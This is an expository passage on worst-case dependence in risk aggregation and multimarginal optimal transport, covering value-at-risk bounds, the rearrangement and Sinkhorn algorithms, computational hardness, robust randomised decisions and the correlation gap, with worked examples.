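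If three losses are each uniform between 0 and 100, each has a value-at-risk of 90 at the 90 per cent level, so comonotonic losses have a total value-at-risk of 270. But three variables that are uniform between 90 and 100 can depend on each other so that their sum is always 285. The worst-case value-at-risk is therefore 285, which is also the worst-case expected shortfall. A bank that adds up its separate values-at-risk gets 270, the figure for perfect positive dependence, and may wrongly believe that this is the most cautious figure possible.

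### Convolution bounds

In many models of insurance claims and financial losses, the losses have no upper limit. Such losses cannot form a joint mix in the tail, because one of them can exceed any constant while the others stay above their own thresholds. The worst-case value-at-risk is therefore below the sum of the expected shortfalls.

Blanchet, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation*, found a sharper bound for this case. Let α be the tail probability, such as 0.01, and divide it into parts β₀, β₁, …, βₙ with β₀ > 0. For each loss Xᵢ, ignore the top share βᵢ of its distribution and let Rᵢ be its average over the next share β₀. Then

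worst-case value-at-risk ≤ R₁ + … + Rₙ,

and the convolution bound is the lowest value of the right-hand side over all ways of dividing α.

To see why this works, suppose the total is at least v on an event of probability α. Removing the outcomes in which any Xᵢ is in its top share βᵢ reduces this probability by at most β₁ + … + βₙ, so at least β₀ is left. Over the remaining outcomes, each Xᵢ averages at most Rᵢ, and the total still averages at least v.

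The right-hand side is the sum of the expected shortfalls when β₀ = α. As β₀ shrinks to zero, it becomes a sum of quantiles, which is the bound we get by splitting the threshold. The convolution bound is at least as good as both. Blanchet and colleagues prove that it is exact for two losses. For any number of losses, it is exact if the densities all decrease or all increase in the tail, and in some cases where large losses are rare enough to be mutually exclusive. Decreasing tails are common in insurance and finance, so the bound is exact for many standard models.

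In one example, eight losses each exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x)², a Pareto distribution often used for large claims. At the 99 per cent level, each loss has a value-at-risk of 9 and an expected shortfall of 19. The convolution bound is lowest when each of β₁, …, β₈ is 1/5600, which gives a worst-case value-at-risk of 141.7 for the sum, compared with 72 when the losses are comonotonic.

Under the worst dependence, there is a 0.86 per cent probability that all eight losses lie between 9.7 and 73.8 and add up to exactly 141.7. There is a 0.14 per cent probability that one loss exceeds 73.8 and the other seven lie between 9 and 9.7, which also brings the total to at least 141.7. The largest losses occur one at a time because each needs only small losses from the other seven to bring the total to 141.7.

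### How wide the range can be

*Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the worst-case value-at-risk of identical losses with decreasing tails, and plots the best and worst values for 8 and 100 Pareto losses. For the distribution above, the formula simplifies to 2√(n(n − 1)/α) − n. The table shows the values at the 99 per cent level.

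| Number of losses | Best value-at-risk | Comonotonic value-at-risk | Worst value-at-risk | Worst expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 26.3 | 38 |
| 8 | 9 | 72 | 141.7 | 152 |
| 100 | 81.8 | 900 | 1,890 | 1,900 |

The best value cannot be below 9, because the total is at least as large as any single loss. With 100 losses the best value is higher than 9, because the lower 99 per cent of each distribution averages about 0.818 and 100 such variables can have a constant sum of about 81.8.

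For eight losses, the worst value is almost sixteen times the best, even though we know every marginal exactly. Capital requirements based only on the marginals can differ by this much depending on what the bank assumes about dependence. The last two columns also show that the advantage of value-at-risk over expected shortfall disappears in large portfolios. With 100 losses, the two worst cases differ by only about half a per cent.

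The total loss tends to have a narrower range of possible distributions when the losses in a portfolio have different marginals. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation*, prove that if we replace each marginal with the average of all the marginal distributions, every distribution of the total that was possible before is still possible. The worst-case value-at-risk after this replacement is therefore an upper bound on the original portfolio's value-at-risk.

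### The rearrangement algorithm

When the losses have different distributions, analysts often use the rearrangement algorithm, which Puccetti and Rüschendorf published in 2012. It approximates the upper tail of each loss by N equally likely values and writes them in a column of a matrix. Each row is one outcome, and its sum is the total loss. Reordering a column changes the dependence but not the marginal. The algorithm reorders the columns to try to make the smallest row sum as large as possible, because the total loss in the tail is always at least that sum.

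The algorithm takes one column at a time and sorts it in the opposite order to the sum of the other columns, so that its largest value goes in the row where that sum is smallest. This never lowers the smallest row sum. After each full pass through the columns, the algorithm stops if the smallest row sum has risen by no more than a chosen tolerance.

The table follows an example from Blanchet and colleagues in which three losses each take the values 1, 2 and 3. The last two columns add a different starting order.

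| | Sorted start | Result | Different start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Row 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Smallest row sum | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

From the sorted start, the algorithm reverses the first column, because the other two add up to 2, 4 and 6. The first and third columns then add up to 4 in every row, so the algorithm leaves the second column unchanged. It leaves the third unchanged for the same reason and stops with a smallest row sum of 5. From the other start, the second and third columns add up to 3, 5 and 4. Arranging the first column in the opposite order to these sums makes every row add up to 6, which is the best possible value because the smallest row sum cannot exceed the average, 6.

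The rearrangement algorithm can stop at an arrangement in which each column is countermonotonic with the sum of the others, even though a better arrangement exists. Trying several starting orders helps but does not guarantee finding the best one. Finding the best arrangement is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

The algorithm usually runs twice, once with the tail values rounded down and once with them rounded up, and reports the two results as an interval. A narrow interval means that the rounding matters little, but the arrangement may still not be the best one. In the small example, the interval is [5, 5] but the true value is 6.

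The convolution bound provides a check on the algorithm. The algorithm's lower figure comes from an actual dependence, so the worst case is at least that high, and the convolution bound is an upper limit. Blanchet and colleagues compared the two by computing the highest level that a sum of 60 variables with Pareto, lognormal and gamma distributions can always reach. The algorithm gave an interval from 539.51 to 539.62, and the convolution bound was 539.56. The true value therefore lies between 539.51 and 539.56, although no theorem guarantees that either method is exact for this mixture of distributions. For the three-by-three matrix, the convolution bound is 6, which shows that the algorithm stopped too early.

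## Computing the worst case

The linear program for the worst case has one unknown for each of the Nⁿ combinations of values, so for most problems it is too large to write down. Its dual has only nN unknowns, the values of the dual functions. The dual still has a constraint for every combination, but an algorithm can start with a few constraints and add others as needed, so the usual approach is to solve the dual.

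### The separation problem

Suppose an algorithm proposes dual functions φ₁, …, φₙ. They are valid only if their sum never exceeds the payoff. To check this, we solve the separation problem:

minimise g(x₁, …, xₙ) − φ₁(x₁) − … − φₙ(xₙ) over all combinations (x₁, …, xₙ).

If the minimum is zero or more, the dual functions are valid. If it is −s, with s > 0, the largest constraint violation is s, and it occurs at the minimising combination. Subtracting s from φ₁ then makes the functions valid, so even functions that violate the constraints give a lower bound on the worst-case expected payoff after this correction.

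Column generation repeats this check. It solves the linear program for a short list of combinations, takes the dual functions from the solution and solves the separation problem for them. If some combination violates its constraint, the algorithm adds that combination to the list and solves the linear program again. If none does, the current joint distribution is a worst case.

The factory earns 100 when both suppliers are on time. If the linear program starts with only the outcomes "both on time", "only A" and "neither", just one joint distribution has the right marginals, and its expected payoff is 60. The matching dual functions are φ₁ = 0, and φ₂ = 100 if B is on time and 0 if not. When only B is on time, their sum exceeds the factory's payoff by 100, so the worst case lies between 60 − 100 = −40 and 60. Adding the outcome "only B" lowers the program's value to 30, and the new dual functions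 satisfy every constraint, so 30 is the worst case.

Column generation often finishes after a few rounds, but nobody has proved that it always does. The ellipsoid method, which repeatedly shrinks a region known to contain the solution, is slow in practice but needs to solve the separation problem only polynomially many times. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà use it to show that, for any family of payoffs, we can compute the worst case exactly in time polynomial in n and N if and only if we can solve the separation problem in polynomial time. The payoff must have a short description, such as a formula, because reading a list of Nⁿ payoffs would take too long.

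The "only if" part is from Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2020), *Hardness results for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems*. Suppose we could also choose the marginals, to minimise the worst-case expected payoff minus the sum E[φ₁(X₁)] + … + E[φₙ(Xₙ)]. The best choice would put all the probability on a single combination, the one that solves the separation problem. This difference is convex in the marginals, and each evaluation takes one worst-case computation, so a fast algorithm for the worst case would give a fast algorithm for the separation problem. A similar equivalence holds for approximate solutions.

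### Payoffs with a useful structure

This result turns a question about joint distributions into a search for one best combination, for which there are many standard algorithms. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà apply it to three families of payoffs.

In one family, the payoff is a sum of terms that each involve only a few neighbouring variables. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà give the example of an incompressible fluid, where Xₜ is a particle's position at time t. The particles always fill the space evenly, so every marginal is uniform. The quantity to minimize is the sum of the squared distances that a particle moves between successive times, including a last move to a destination that depends on its starting point. An algorithm can solve the separation problem by fixing each starting point in turn and working forward in time, storing the best path to each position. With 51 positions and six times,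 this takes under a million steps for all starting points together, although there are 51⁶, or about 18 billion, possible paths. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà computed an exact solution on a laptop.

Another family consists of payoffs that take only two values, such as 1 if a network is connected and 0 if not. Each link works with a known probability, but the dependence between failures is unknown. In one small network, the probability of a connection is 40 per cent in the worst case, about 60 per cent under independence and 90 per cent in the best case. To solve the separation problem, we first find the lowest value of −φ₁(x₁) − … − φₙ(xₙ) among the disconnected outcomes. This is a minimum cut problem, which looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits the network. We then compare that value with 1 plus the lowest value among all outcomes, which we find one link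 at a time. An approximate version of the method solved networks with 400 links, and so 2⁴⁰⁰ possible outcomes. The worst case is easier to compute exactly than the probability under independence, which is NP-hard to compute.

The remaining family contains payoffs that equal a sum of a few products except at a limited number of combinations of outcomes. For example, the final value of a stock held for n years is the initial investment times the product of n yearly returns. If we know the distribution of each year's return but not how the returns depend on one another, finding the lowest expected final value is a transport problem. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà approximated this value in less than a second for 30 years with ten possible returns per year. Their algorithms for this family are only approximate, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of products in the sum.

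The same approach works for total losses when each loss is a whole number from 0 to N − 1. We consider the losses one at a time and store the best value of the dual functions for each running total. For each of the n losses, there are fewer than nN running totals and N possible values, so solving the separation problem takes about n²N² steps. This lets us compute the exact worst-case probability that the total reaches a reserve, whereas the rearrangement algorithm may stop before finding it. The restriction to whole numbers matters because losses with many digits can produce exponentially many totals.

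### Payoffs for which the problem is hard

The worst case can be hard to compute even when the payoff has a short formula. Suppose we choose one person from each of n groups, and the payoff is minus the number of pairs who know each other, which is a sum of functions of two variables each. The minimum payoff is −n(n − 1)/2 exactly when we can choose n people who all know one another, and deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-hard. With all dual functions equal to zero, the separation problem is this same minimisation, so computing the worst case is NP-hard.

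The fluid payoffs above also consisted of functions of pairs, but each position interacted only with its neighbours in time, whereas here every group interacts with every other. This payoff is also a sum of at most n²N² products, one for each pair of acquaintances, so the limit on the number of products in the investment example is necessary too.

Altschuler and Boix-Adserà find the same difficulty with several costs that are lower when the variables are spread apart. In one example from quantum chemistry, the variables are the positions of electrons and the cost is their potential energy. They prove hardness for a related model of charged particles in crystals and conjecture it for electrons.

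The comonotonic copula maximizes the expected value of a supermodular payoff, but there is no general formula for the minimum with three or more variables. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà show that finding the minimum is NP-hard when each variable is 0 or 1. Because the negative of a supermodular payoff is a submodular cost, this means that finding the maximum expected value of a submodular cost is also NP-hard.

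The proof uses the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. Let Xᵢ indicate which group point i belongs to, and let the cost be the number of links between the groups. This cost is submodular, and when the dual functions are zero, the separation problem is to find a maximum cut.

The hardness result extends to costs that increase in every variable. Moving point i from group 0 to group 1 lowers the number of links between the groups by at most dᵢ, the number of links at that point. Adding d₁X₁ + … + dₙXₙ therefore makes the cost increasing and keeps it submodular. The marginals fix the expected value of this sum, so adding it shifts the worst case by a known amount, and a fast algorithm for the new cost would also solve the old problem. This directly proves the hardness result for increasing submodular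 costs that Chen and colleagues attribute to Agrawal and others.

*Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) also relates the separation problem for submodular costs to maximum cut, and contrasts these costs with supermodular ones. For a supermodular cost, the comonotonic worst case has at most n + 1 outcomes, so we have to evaluate the cost at most n + 1 times. If p₁ ≥ … ≥ pₙ, the first i variables equal 1 and the rest equal 0 with probability pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁, where p₀ = 1 and pₙ₊₁ = 0.

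When the worst case is hard to compute exactly, the expected cost under independence can sometimes approximate it. For nonnegative, increasing submodular costs, Agrawal and colleagues prove that this expected cost is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the worst case.

### Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn algorithm

The most popular algorithm for these problems, the Sinkhorn algorithm, solves a slightly different problem. It minimises

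E_P[g(X₁, …, Xₙ)] − τH(P), where H(P) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

H(P) is the entropy of the joint distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many combinations, and τ > 0 controls how much weight it gets. The solution always has the form

p(x) = d₁(x₁) × … × dₙ(xₙ) × e^(−g(x)/τ),

so we only have to find the factors d₁, …, dₙ that give the right marginals. The algorithm finds them as follows.

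1. Set every factor to 1.
2. Choose a variable Xᵢ and add up p(x) over all combinations with xᵢ = v, for each value v. This gives the current marginal of Xᵢ.
3. Multiply dᵢ(v) by the required probability of v divided by the current one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other variables, in turn, until all the marginals are nearly right.
5. Scale down any probabilities that are still too high, and distribute the missing probability as if the variables were independent, so that every marginal is exactly right.

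Step 3 corrects one marginal but usually disturbs the others, although the errors shrink over time. The table shows the first two corrections for the factory, with τ = 50.

| | Start | After correcting A | After correcting B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 0.135 | 0.083 | 0.214 | 0.338 |
| Only A on time | 1 | 0.617 | 0.322 | 0.362 |
| Only B on time | 1 | 0.150 | 0.386 | 0.262 |
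| Neither on time | 1 | 0.150 | 0.078 | 0.038 |
| Total for A on time | 1.135 | 0.700 | 0.536 | 0.700 |
| Total for B on time | 1.135 | 0.233 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

In the limit, expected earnings are 33.8, while the true worst case is 30. The entropy term causes this bias by giving "neither on time" a positive probability. With τ = 20 the result is 30.3, and with a very large τ it approaches 42, the value under independence. The bias makes the worst case look better than it is, because the result comes from an actual joint distribution and none can give less than 30.

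Entropy is between 0 and n log N, so the bias is at most τn log N. For the factory with τ = 20, this limit is 27.7, far more than the actual bias of 0.3. The algorithm also gives a lower bound on the worst case. After each correction the probabilities add up to 1, so none exceeds 1. By the formula for p(x), the sum of the functions τ log d₁, …, τ log dₙ therefore never exceeds the payoff, so they are valid dual functions. With τ = 1, they give a lower bound of 28.9 on the factory's worst case, and the joint distribution gives an upper bound of 30.0.

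A smaller τ reduces the bias but requires more iterations and can cause numerical errors. With τ = 0.1, the factor e^(−g(x)/τ) for the factory's payoff of 100 is e^(−1000), which an ordinary computer rounds to zero.

Each correction takes a lot of computation unless the payoff has some structure, because step 2 sums Nⁿ terms. For the fluid, we can compute the sum by working forward in time, as in the separation problem. For the investor, we can approximate e^(−g(x)/τ) by a polynomial in the product of the returns. Each power of a product is a product of powers, so the sum over all combinations factors into one sum per year.

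Adding up all the combinations can be much harder than finding the best one. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà describe a family of submodular payoffs for which even one Sinkhorn iteration is as hard as a counting problem that researchers believe has no fast algorithm. The worst case for these payoffs is the comonotonic copula, which we can find by sorting.

### Faster algorithms for arbitrary payoffs

If the payoff has no known structure, an algorithm must use the full list of Nⁿ values. *Faster Algorithms for Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (Augustino, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the running times of different methods. Let κ be the payoff's range divided by the allowed error, so that κ = 100 for an error of 1 per cent of the range. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

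| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| Sinkhorn | n³Nⁿκ² |
| Accelerated Sinkhorn | n³Nⁿ⁺¹ᐟ³κ⁴ᐟ³ |
| Augustino and colleagues, with a penalty for wrong marginals | n³Nⁿκ |
| Augustino and colleagues, with partial couplings | n²Nⁿκ |

The last method first looks for a partial coupling, in which each value has at most its required probability. It then fills in the missing probability as if the variables were independent. This could raise the expected cost a great deal, so the method instead maximises a benefit, defined as the highest possible cost minus the actual cost. The benefit is never negative, so filling in the missing probability can't reduce it.

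Augustino and colleagues also prove that there is little room for further improvement. If the number of variables is fixed and the error is fixed and sufficiently small relative to the payoff's range, any classical algorithm that returns a nearly worst joint distribution must, for some problems, read at least a constant multiple of Nⁿ/(log N)² payoffs. This can be a small share of the full list, but it grows almost as fast as Nⁿ when N increases, even though a short list of outcomes is enough to describe the answer. A quantum computer could do this with roughly the square root of Nⁿ⁺¹ queries. That is still exponential in n, so handling many variables requires a structured payoff.

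*Low-Rank Tensor Representations for Efficient Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (2026) gives an accelerated version of the Sinkhorn algorithm. It adjusts all the dual functions together, using momentum from earlier rounds, and also corrects one marginal exactly, as the standard algorithm does.

### Cutting planes for continuous marginals

With continuous marginals, each dual function has infinitely many values. A cutting-plane method therefore restricts the dual functions to combinations of finitely many test functions. If these are linear between chosen points called knots, the unknowns are the dual functions' values at the knots. The method solves a linear program with finitely many constraints, searches for a point where the dual functions exceed the payoff, adds the constraint at that point and repeats.

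Neufeld and Xiang develop this approach in *Numerical method for feasible and approximately optimal solutions of multi-marginal optimal transport* (2022). They build the first list of points by matching the knots of the different variables in order, then solve a series of linear programs. Each program also gives a discrete joint distribution, but its marginals match the true ones only in the expectations of the test functions. Replacing each discrete value with a random value from the part of the marginal it represents gives a true coupling. The expected payoff of this coupling is an upper bound on the worst-case expected payoff, and the dual functions give a lower bound.

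For example, let the payoff be U₁U₂, with both variables uniform on [0,1], and put knots at 0, ½ and 1. With these test functions, each marginal reduces to probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ at the three knots. The worst coupling of the discrete variables is countermonotonic and gives a lower bound of ½ × ¼ = 0.125. To get the upper bound, we replace 0 with a random value from the lowest quarter of the interval, ½ with one from the middle half and 1 with one from the top quarter, drawing independently for U₁ and U₂. The expected payoff is then about 0.180. The true worst case is 1/6, or about 0.167. With eleven evenly spaced knots, the bounds are 0.1650 and 0.1674.

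We can judge the accuracy of the answer from the gap between the bounds, even without knowing the true value. But the lower bound is valid only if the search for violated constraints is reliable. This search is again the separation problem, now over a continuous region, so it can be very difficult when the payoff depends on many variables.

*A dynamical formulation of multi-marginal optimal transport* (2025) computes a flow of probability on a grid in time and space. The paper tests the method on a squared-distance cost in one dimension, for which the exact solution is known. Its tests with three marginals use a grid over all three variables, and each further marginal would multiply the number of grid points.

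### Neural networks

We can avoid a grid by using a neural network for each dual function. We train the networks to raise the sum of their expectations, with a penalty wherever their outputs add up to more than the payoff. Each network takes only one variable as input, so we can estimate its expectation by sampling from that variable's marginal.

The result may not be a valid bound, however, because a penalty can leave some constraints violated. Suppose a payoff of ten uniform variables is −100 when all ten are in their top 1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The comonotonic copula gives this event probability 0.01, so the worst-case expected payoff is −1. If we check the constraint at independently drawn points, each point has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of falling in this region. Networks that always output 0 would pass any practical number of checks, giving an estimated worst case of 0. To get a guaranteed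 bound from their output, we would have to find the largest violation, which means solving the separation problem. Training may also produce poor dual functions, so even a valid bound could be far from the worst case.

Neural networks can represent the coupling instead. *A deep learning approach to multi-marginal optimal transport via Hilbert space embeddings* (2025) looks for maps that send one variable to each of the others, and penalises the distance between the resulting marginals and the required ones. The penalty may leave the marginals slightly wrong. The joint distribution would then lie outside the Fréchet ambiguity set, and its expected payoff could be lower than the true worst case.

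Entropic regularisation removes the constraints from the dual problem, which makes it easier to train neural networks. *Neural Estimation for Scaling Entropic Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (2025) applies neural networks to the regularised problem. The entropy term still biases the result, and training may add further error.

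## Choosing an action against the worst dependence

In distributionally robust optimisation, we choose the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff, which may not be the best action under independence. Suppose a plant needs one working pump and can install either two pumps that each work with probability 0.9 or a single pump that works with probability 0.95.

| | Independent failures | Worst dependence |
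|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| One better pump | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the worst case for the pair, both pumps always fail together, so the second adds nothing and the single pump is the better choice. The pair is better if the pumps fail independently.

The pair fails only if both pumps fail, which has probability q. It is the better choice if q is below 0.05, meaning that the second pump fails in fewer than half of the cases in which the first does. An engineer may be confident of that without being able to estimate q, and then the Fréchet set is too cautious for this decision.

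### When each action has its own worst copula

The factory with two suppliers can make a product that needs both parts and earns 100, or a simpler product that needs either part and earns 50. If b is the probability that both suppliers are on time, the probability that at least one is on time is 0.7 + 0.6 − b. The expected earnings are therefore 100b for the first product and 65 − 50b for the simpler one.

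| Probability that both are on time | 0.30 | 0.42 (independent) | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product that needs both parts | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Product that needs either part | 50 | 44 | 35 |

The product that needs both parts has a worst case of 30, and the product that needs either part has a worst case of 35, so the robust choice is the one that needs either part. Its worst copula is comonotonic, while the other product's is countermonotonic. Because the worst copula depends on the product, we can't fix one copula first and then optimise against it. Under the comonotonic copula, for example, we would choose the product that needs both parts, at 60 against 35, despite its lower worst case.

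### Randomised actions

Suppose two fair coins may depend on each other in any way. Betting that they match and betting that they differ each have a worst-case winning probability of 0, because the coins might always differ or always match. A bettor can instead toss a third fair coin, independent of the first two, and bet on a match if it lands heads and on a difference if it lands tails. If the first two coins match with probability m, this strategy wins with probability ½m + ½(1 − m) = ½, whatever m is.

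The factory can do the same. If it makes the product that needs both parts with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, its expected earnings are

(1/3) × 100b + (2/3) × (65 − 50b) = 43.3

for every b. This beats the 35 that the best single product guarantees.

The minimax theorem explains why no mixture can guarantee more. Let μ be a mixture of finitely many actions, and write g(μ, x) for its average payoff at x. The expected payoff is linear in μ and in P, and the Fréchet set is convex and weakly compact. If the payoffs are bounded and lower semicontinuous, Sion's version of the theorem gives

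max over μ of min over P of E_P[g(μ, X)] = min over P of max over μ of E_P[g(μ, X)].

On the left-hand side, the decision-maker commits to a mixture before the adversary picks the joint distribution, while on the right the adversary goes first. For the factory, the right-hand side is the minimum over b of the larger of 100b and 65 − 50b. This minimum is 43.3, reached at b = 0.433, where the two expressions are equal. The equality between the two sides can fail without mixtures. If the factory had to choose just one of its two products, the left-hand side would be 35. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) uses Sion's theorem to exchange the two operations in decisions over several periods, which requires several parts of the model to be convex.

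A saddle point is a pair (μ\*, P\*) such that, for every μ and every P in the set,

E_P\*[g(μ, X)] ≤ E_P\*[g(μ\*, X)] ≤ E_P[g(μ\*, X)].

So P\* is a worst joint distribution for the robust mixture μ\*, and μ\* maximises the ordinary expected payoff under P\*. This distribution need not be extreme. For the factory it has b = 0.433, close to the value of 0.42 under independence, and for the coins it can be the independent distribution.

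### When randomising helps

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a rule for choosing between two actions. If both can have their worst result in the same state of the world, we should choose the one whose worst result is higher, and randomising is pointless unless they tie. For example, the pair of pumps is at its worst when both always fail together, and the single pump has 0.95 in that state, as in every other.

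By the minimax theorem, when there are finitely many actions, randomising helps if and only if, under every joint distribution that is worst for the best single action, some other action would do better. Randomising therefore helps with the coins, because a bet on a match does worst only when the coins always differ, and then the opposite bet always wins.

Randomising cannot raise the worst-case expected payoff when the available actions form a convex set and the payoff is concave in the action. By Jensen's inequality, the average action does at least as well in every outcome as randomising does in expectation. If the factory can devote a third of its capacity to one product and two thirds to the other, and earnings scale in proportion, it gets the guarantee of 43.3 without randomising.

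Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, show that randomising can also help when the objective is not an expected payoff. For any ambiguity-averse risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition, there is a problem in which some randomised decision strictly beats every deterministic one. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) notes that the randomised version of a robust problem is often easier to solve, and that randomised decisions suit someone who will take several actions and cares about their total reward.

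All these gains depend on the order of moves. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) allows an adversarial opponent, but only one who does not act after observing the decision-maker's action. An opponent who can wait makes each action do its worst separately, so the guarantee drops from

inf over P of the average payoff to the average of the separate infima.

For the coins this is a drop from ½ to 0, and for the factory it is a drop from 43.3 to (1/3) × 30 + (2/3) × 35 = 33.3. Suppliers' delays are unlikely to depend on a factory's private coin toss, but a competitor who can see which product the factory has chosen might react to that choice.

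The randomising device must also be independent of the uncertain quantities. If we knew only that the third coin was fair, it could land heads exactly when the other two differ, and the mixed bet would always lose. So the guarantee of ½ requires knowing one fact about dependence, which the decision-maker can ensure by choosing a suitable device.

The guarantee applies to the plan as a whole, before the third coin is tossed. Once that coin has landed heads, the decision-maker holds an ordinary bet on a match, whose worst case is again 0, so someone who recalculates after the toss may see no value in the plan. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* that the classic framework of Anscombe and Aumann assumes both that the randomizing device is independent and that the uncertain event settles before the device does. According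 to *Randomize at your own Risk*, Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that such a device can reduce uncertainty to ordinary risk, and used this to question ambiguity aversion. A later section takes up this dispute.

### The correlation gap and the price of correlations

Many planners know only the marginals and optimise as if the quantities were independent. Agrawal and colleagues measure how much this can cost. In their model, each of n items is needed with a known probability, and f(x, S) is the cost of decision x when S is the set of items needed. The correlation gap at x is

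κ(x) = (worst-case expected cost of x) / (expected cost of x under independence).

The price of correlations, which Agrawal and co-authors studied in *Price of Correlations in Stochastic Optimization* in 2012, measures the loss from choosing the wrong decision. Let x_I be the best decision under independence and x_R the robust decision. Then

price of correlations = (worst-case expected cost of x_I) / (worst-case expected cost of x_R).

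Let the cost be 1 if the plant has no working pump and 0 otherwise. The pair of pumps has a correlation gap of 0.10/0.01 = 10. The price of correlations is only 0.10/0.05 = 2, because the robust alternative can also fail.

The price never exceeds the gap at x_I. Write W(x) for the worst-case expected cost and I(x) for the expected cost under independence. Then

W(x_I) = κ(x_I) I(x_I) ≤ κ(x_I) I(x_R) ≤ κ(x_I) W(x_R).

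The first inequality holds because x_I is best under independence, and the second because independence is one of the possible dependences. So a small gap means the planner can safely assume independence when choosing, though the resulting cost estimate may be too low.

### Why the gap is small for submodular costs

The 63 per cent bound from the previous section means that the correlation gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, for nonnegative costs that are increasing and submodular in the set of items. Agrawal and colleagues prove this as follows.

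1. Split each item into copies that share its probability equally, and treat the item as needed if any copy appears. This leaves the worst case unchanged, because putting two copies in one outcome costs no more than putting in one. Under independence, two copies sometimes appear together, so the item is needed less often and the expected cost can only fall. Splitting therefore never reduces the gap.
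2. With enough copies, each has probability 1/K, and some worst joint distribution selects one of K disjoint groups A₁, …, A_K with probability 1/K each. The worst-case expected cost is then the average L of f(A₁), …, f(A_K). Number the groups from the most expensive to the cheapest.
3. Under independence, let R be the set of copies that appear outside A₁. By submodularity, including each member of A₁ with probability 1/K raises the expected cost by at least 1/K of what including all of A₁ would add. Since f(R ∪ A₁) ≥ f(A₁), the total expected cost is at least (1 − 1/K) E[f(R)] + f(A₁)/K.
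4. Repeat this step for A₂, A₃ and so on. The expected cost under independence is at least (1/K) × [f(A₁) + (1 − 1/K) f(A₂) + (1 − 1/K)² f(A₃) + …]. The most expensive groups have the largest weights, so this is at least L × [1 − (1 − 1/K)^K], which is more than (1 − 1/e)L.

No smaller constant works. Suppose each of n machines breaks down on a given day with probability 1/n, and an engineer charges a call-out fee of 1 however many machines need repair. In the worst case, exactly one machine breaks down each day, and the expected fee is 1. Under independence, the expected fee is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 0.75 for two machines, 0.65 for ten and approaches about 0.632 as n grows. The gap, which is the ratio of the worst-case fee to the fee under independence, therefore approaches 1/0.632 ≈ 1.58.

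The same argument covers other increasing costs if we can divide the cost among the items so that no item's share rises when more items join. The shares must recover at least 1/β of the cost, and if we charge each item its share as it arrives, the charges must total at most η times the cost. The gap is then at most ηβe/(e − 1). A submodular cost has η = β = 1, because we can charge each item what it adds to the cost. When a firm must decide where to open depots before it knows which of n towns need service, the bound grows in proportion to log n.

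Some costs fall outside these limits even though serving two sets together never costs more than serving them separately. Suppose there are 100 districts with 100 addresses each, and a van can make only one stop in each district. Each address needs a delivery with probability 0.01, and the firm needs as many vans as there are deliveries in the busiest district. If the addresses order independently, it needs a little over 4 vans on average. If all the addresses in one district order together, with a different district ordering each day, it needs 100. Agrawal and colleagues use this construction to show that the gap can grow almost as fast as √n.

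### Why it can be huge for supermodular costs

With supermodular costs, the gap can grow exponentially. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, here with ten customers, each customer requests one unit of capacity with probability ½, and the requests may or may not be independent. Capacity bought in advance costs 1 per unit for up to nine units, or 12 in total for all ten. Each missing unit costs 1,024 later.

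| Capacity bought in advance | Expected cost under independence | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 521 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 |

If requests are independent, all ten customers make one with probability 1/1,024, so nine units look sufficient. Under the worst-case dependence, that probability is 1/2. The price of correlations is 521/12, or about 43. With twenty customers it is almost 24,000, but the emergency price in the example also doubles with each added customer. An exponential loss therefore requires an exponentially severe penalty as well as strong dependence.

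The robust problem is easy for supermodular costs because the comonotonic copula is worst for every action. If the cost is also convex in the decision, we can find x_R by ordinary convex optimisation.

The price of correlations measures only one kind of mistake. Gao and Kleywegt describe a life insurer whose cost is supermodular in the claims. If all the policyholders have the same survival probability, then under the worst copula they either all survive or all die, which Gao and Kleywegt consider unrealistic unless the policies cover a catastrophe. For example, suppose the insurer has 1,000 policies that each pay 1 with probability 0.01. Each unit of reserve costs 0.02 to hold, and each unit of claims beyond the reserve costs 5.

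| Reserve | Expected cost under independence | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (best under independence) | about 0.4 | 49.4 |
| 1,000 (robust) | 20 | 20 |

The price of correlations is about 2.5, but if the deaths are independent, the robust reserve costs roughly fifty times as much as the reserve chosen by assuming independence. A high price of correlations is therefore a reason to learn more about the dependence before choosing either reserve.

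### The bias of independence when dependence is weak

Loginov (2026), in *Worst-Case Bias of the Independence Assumption for Functions of Two Ordinal Variables*, reverses the usual problem by fixing the copula and asking how wrong the independence assumption can be over all possible marginals. The two inputs are grades, such as 1 to 4, and a scoring table assigns a value g(x, y) to each pair. This analysis is useful when someone designs the table before collecting data, or applies one table to many populations.

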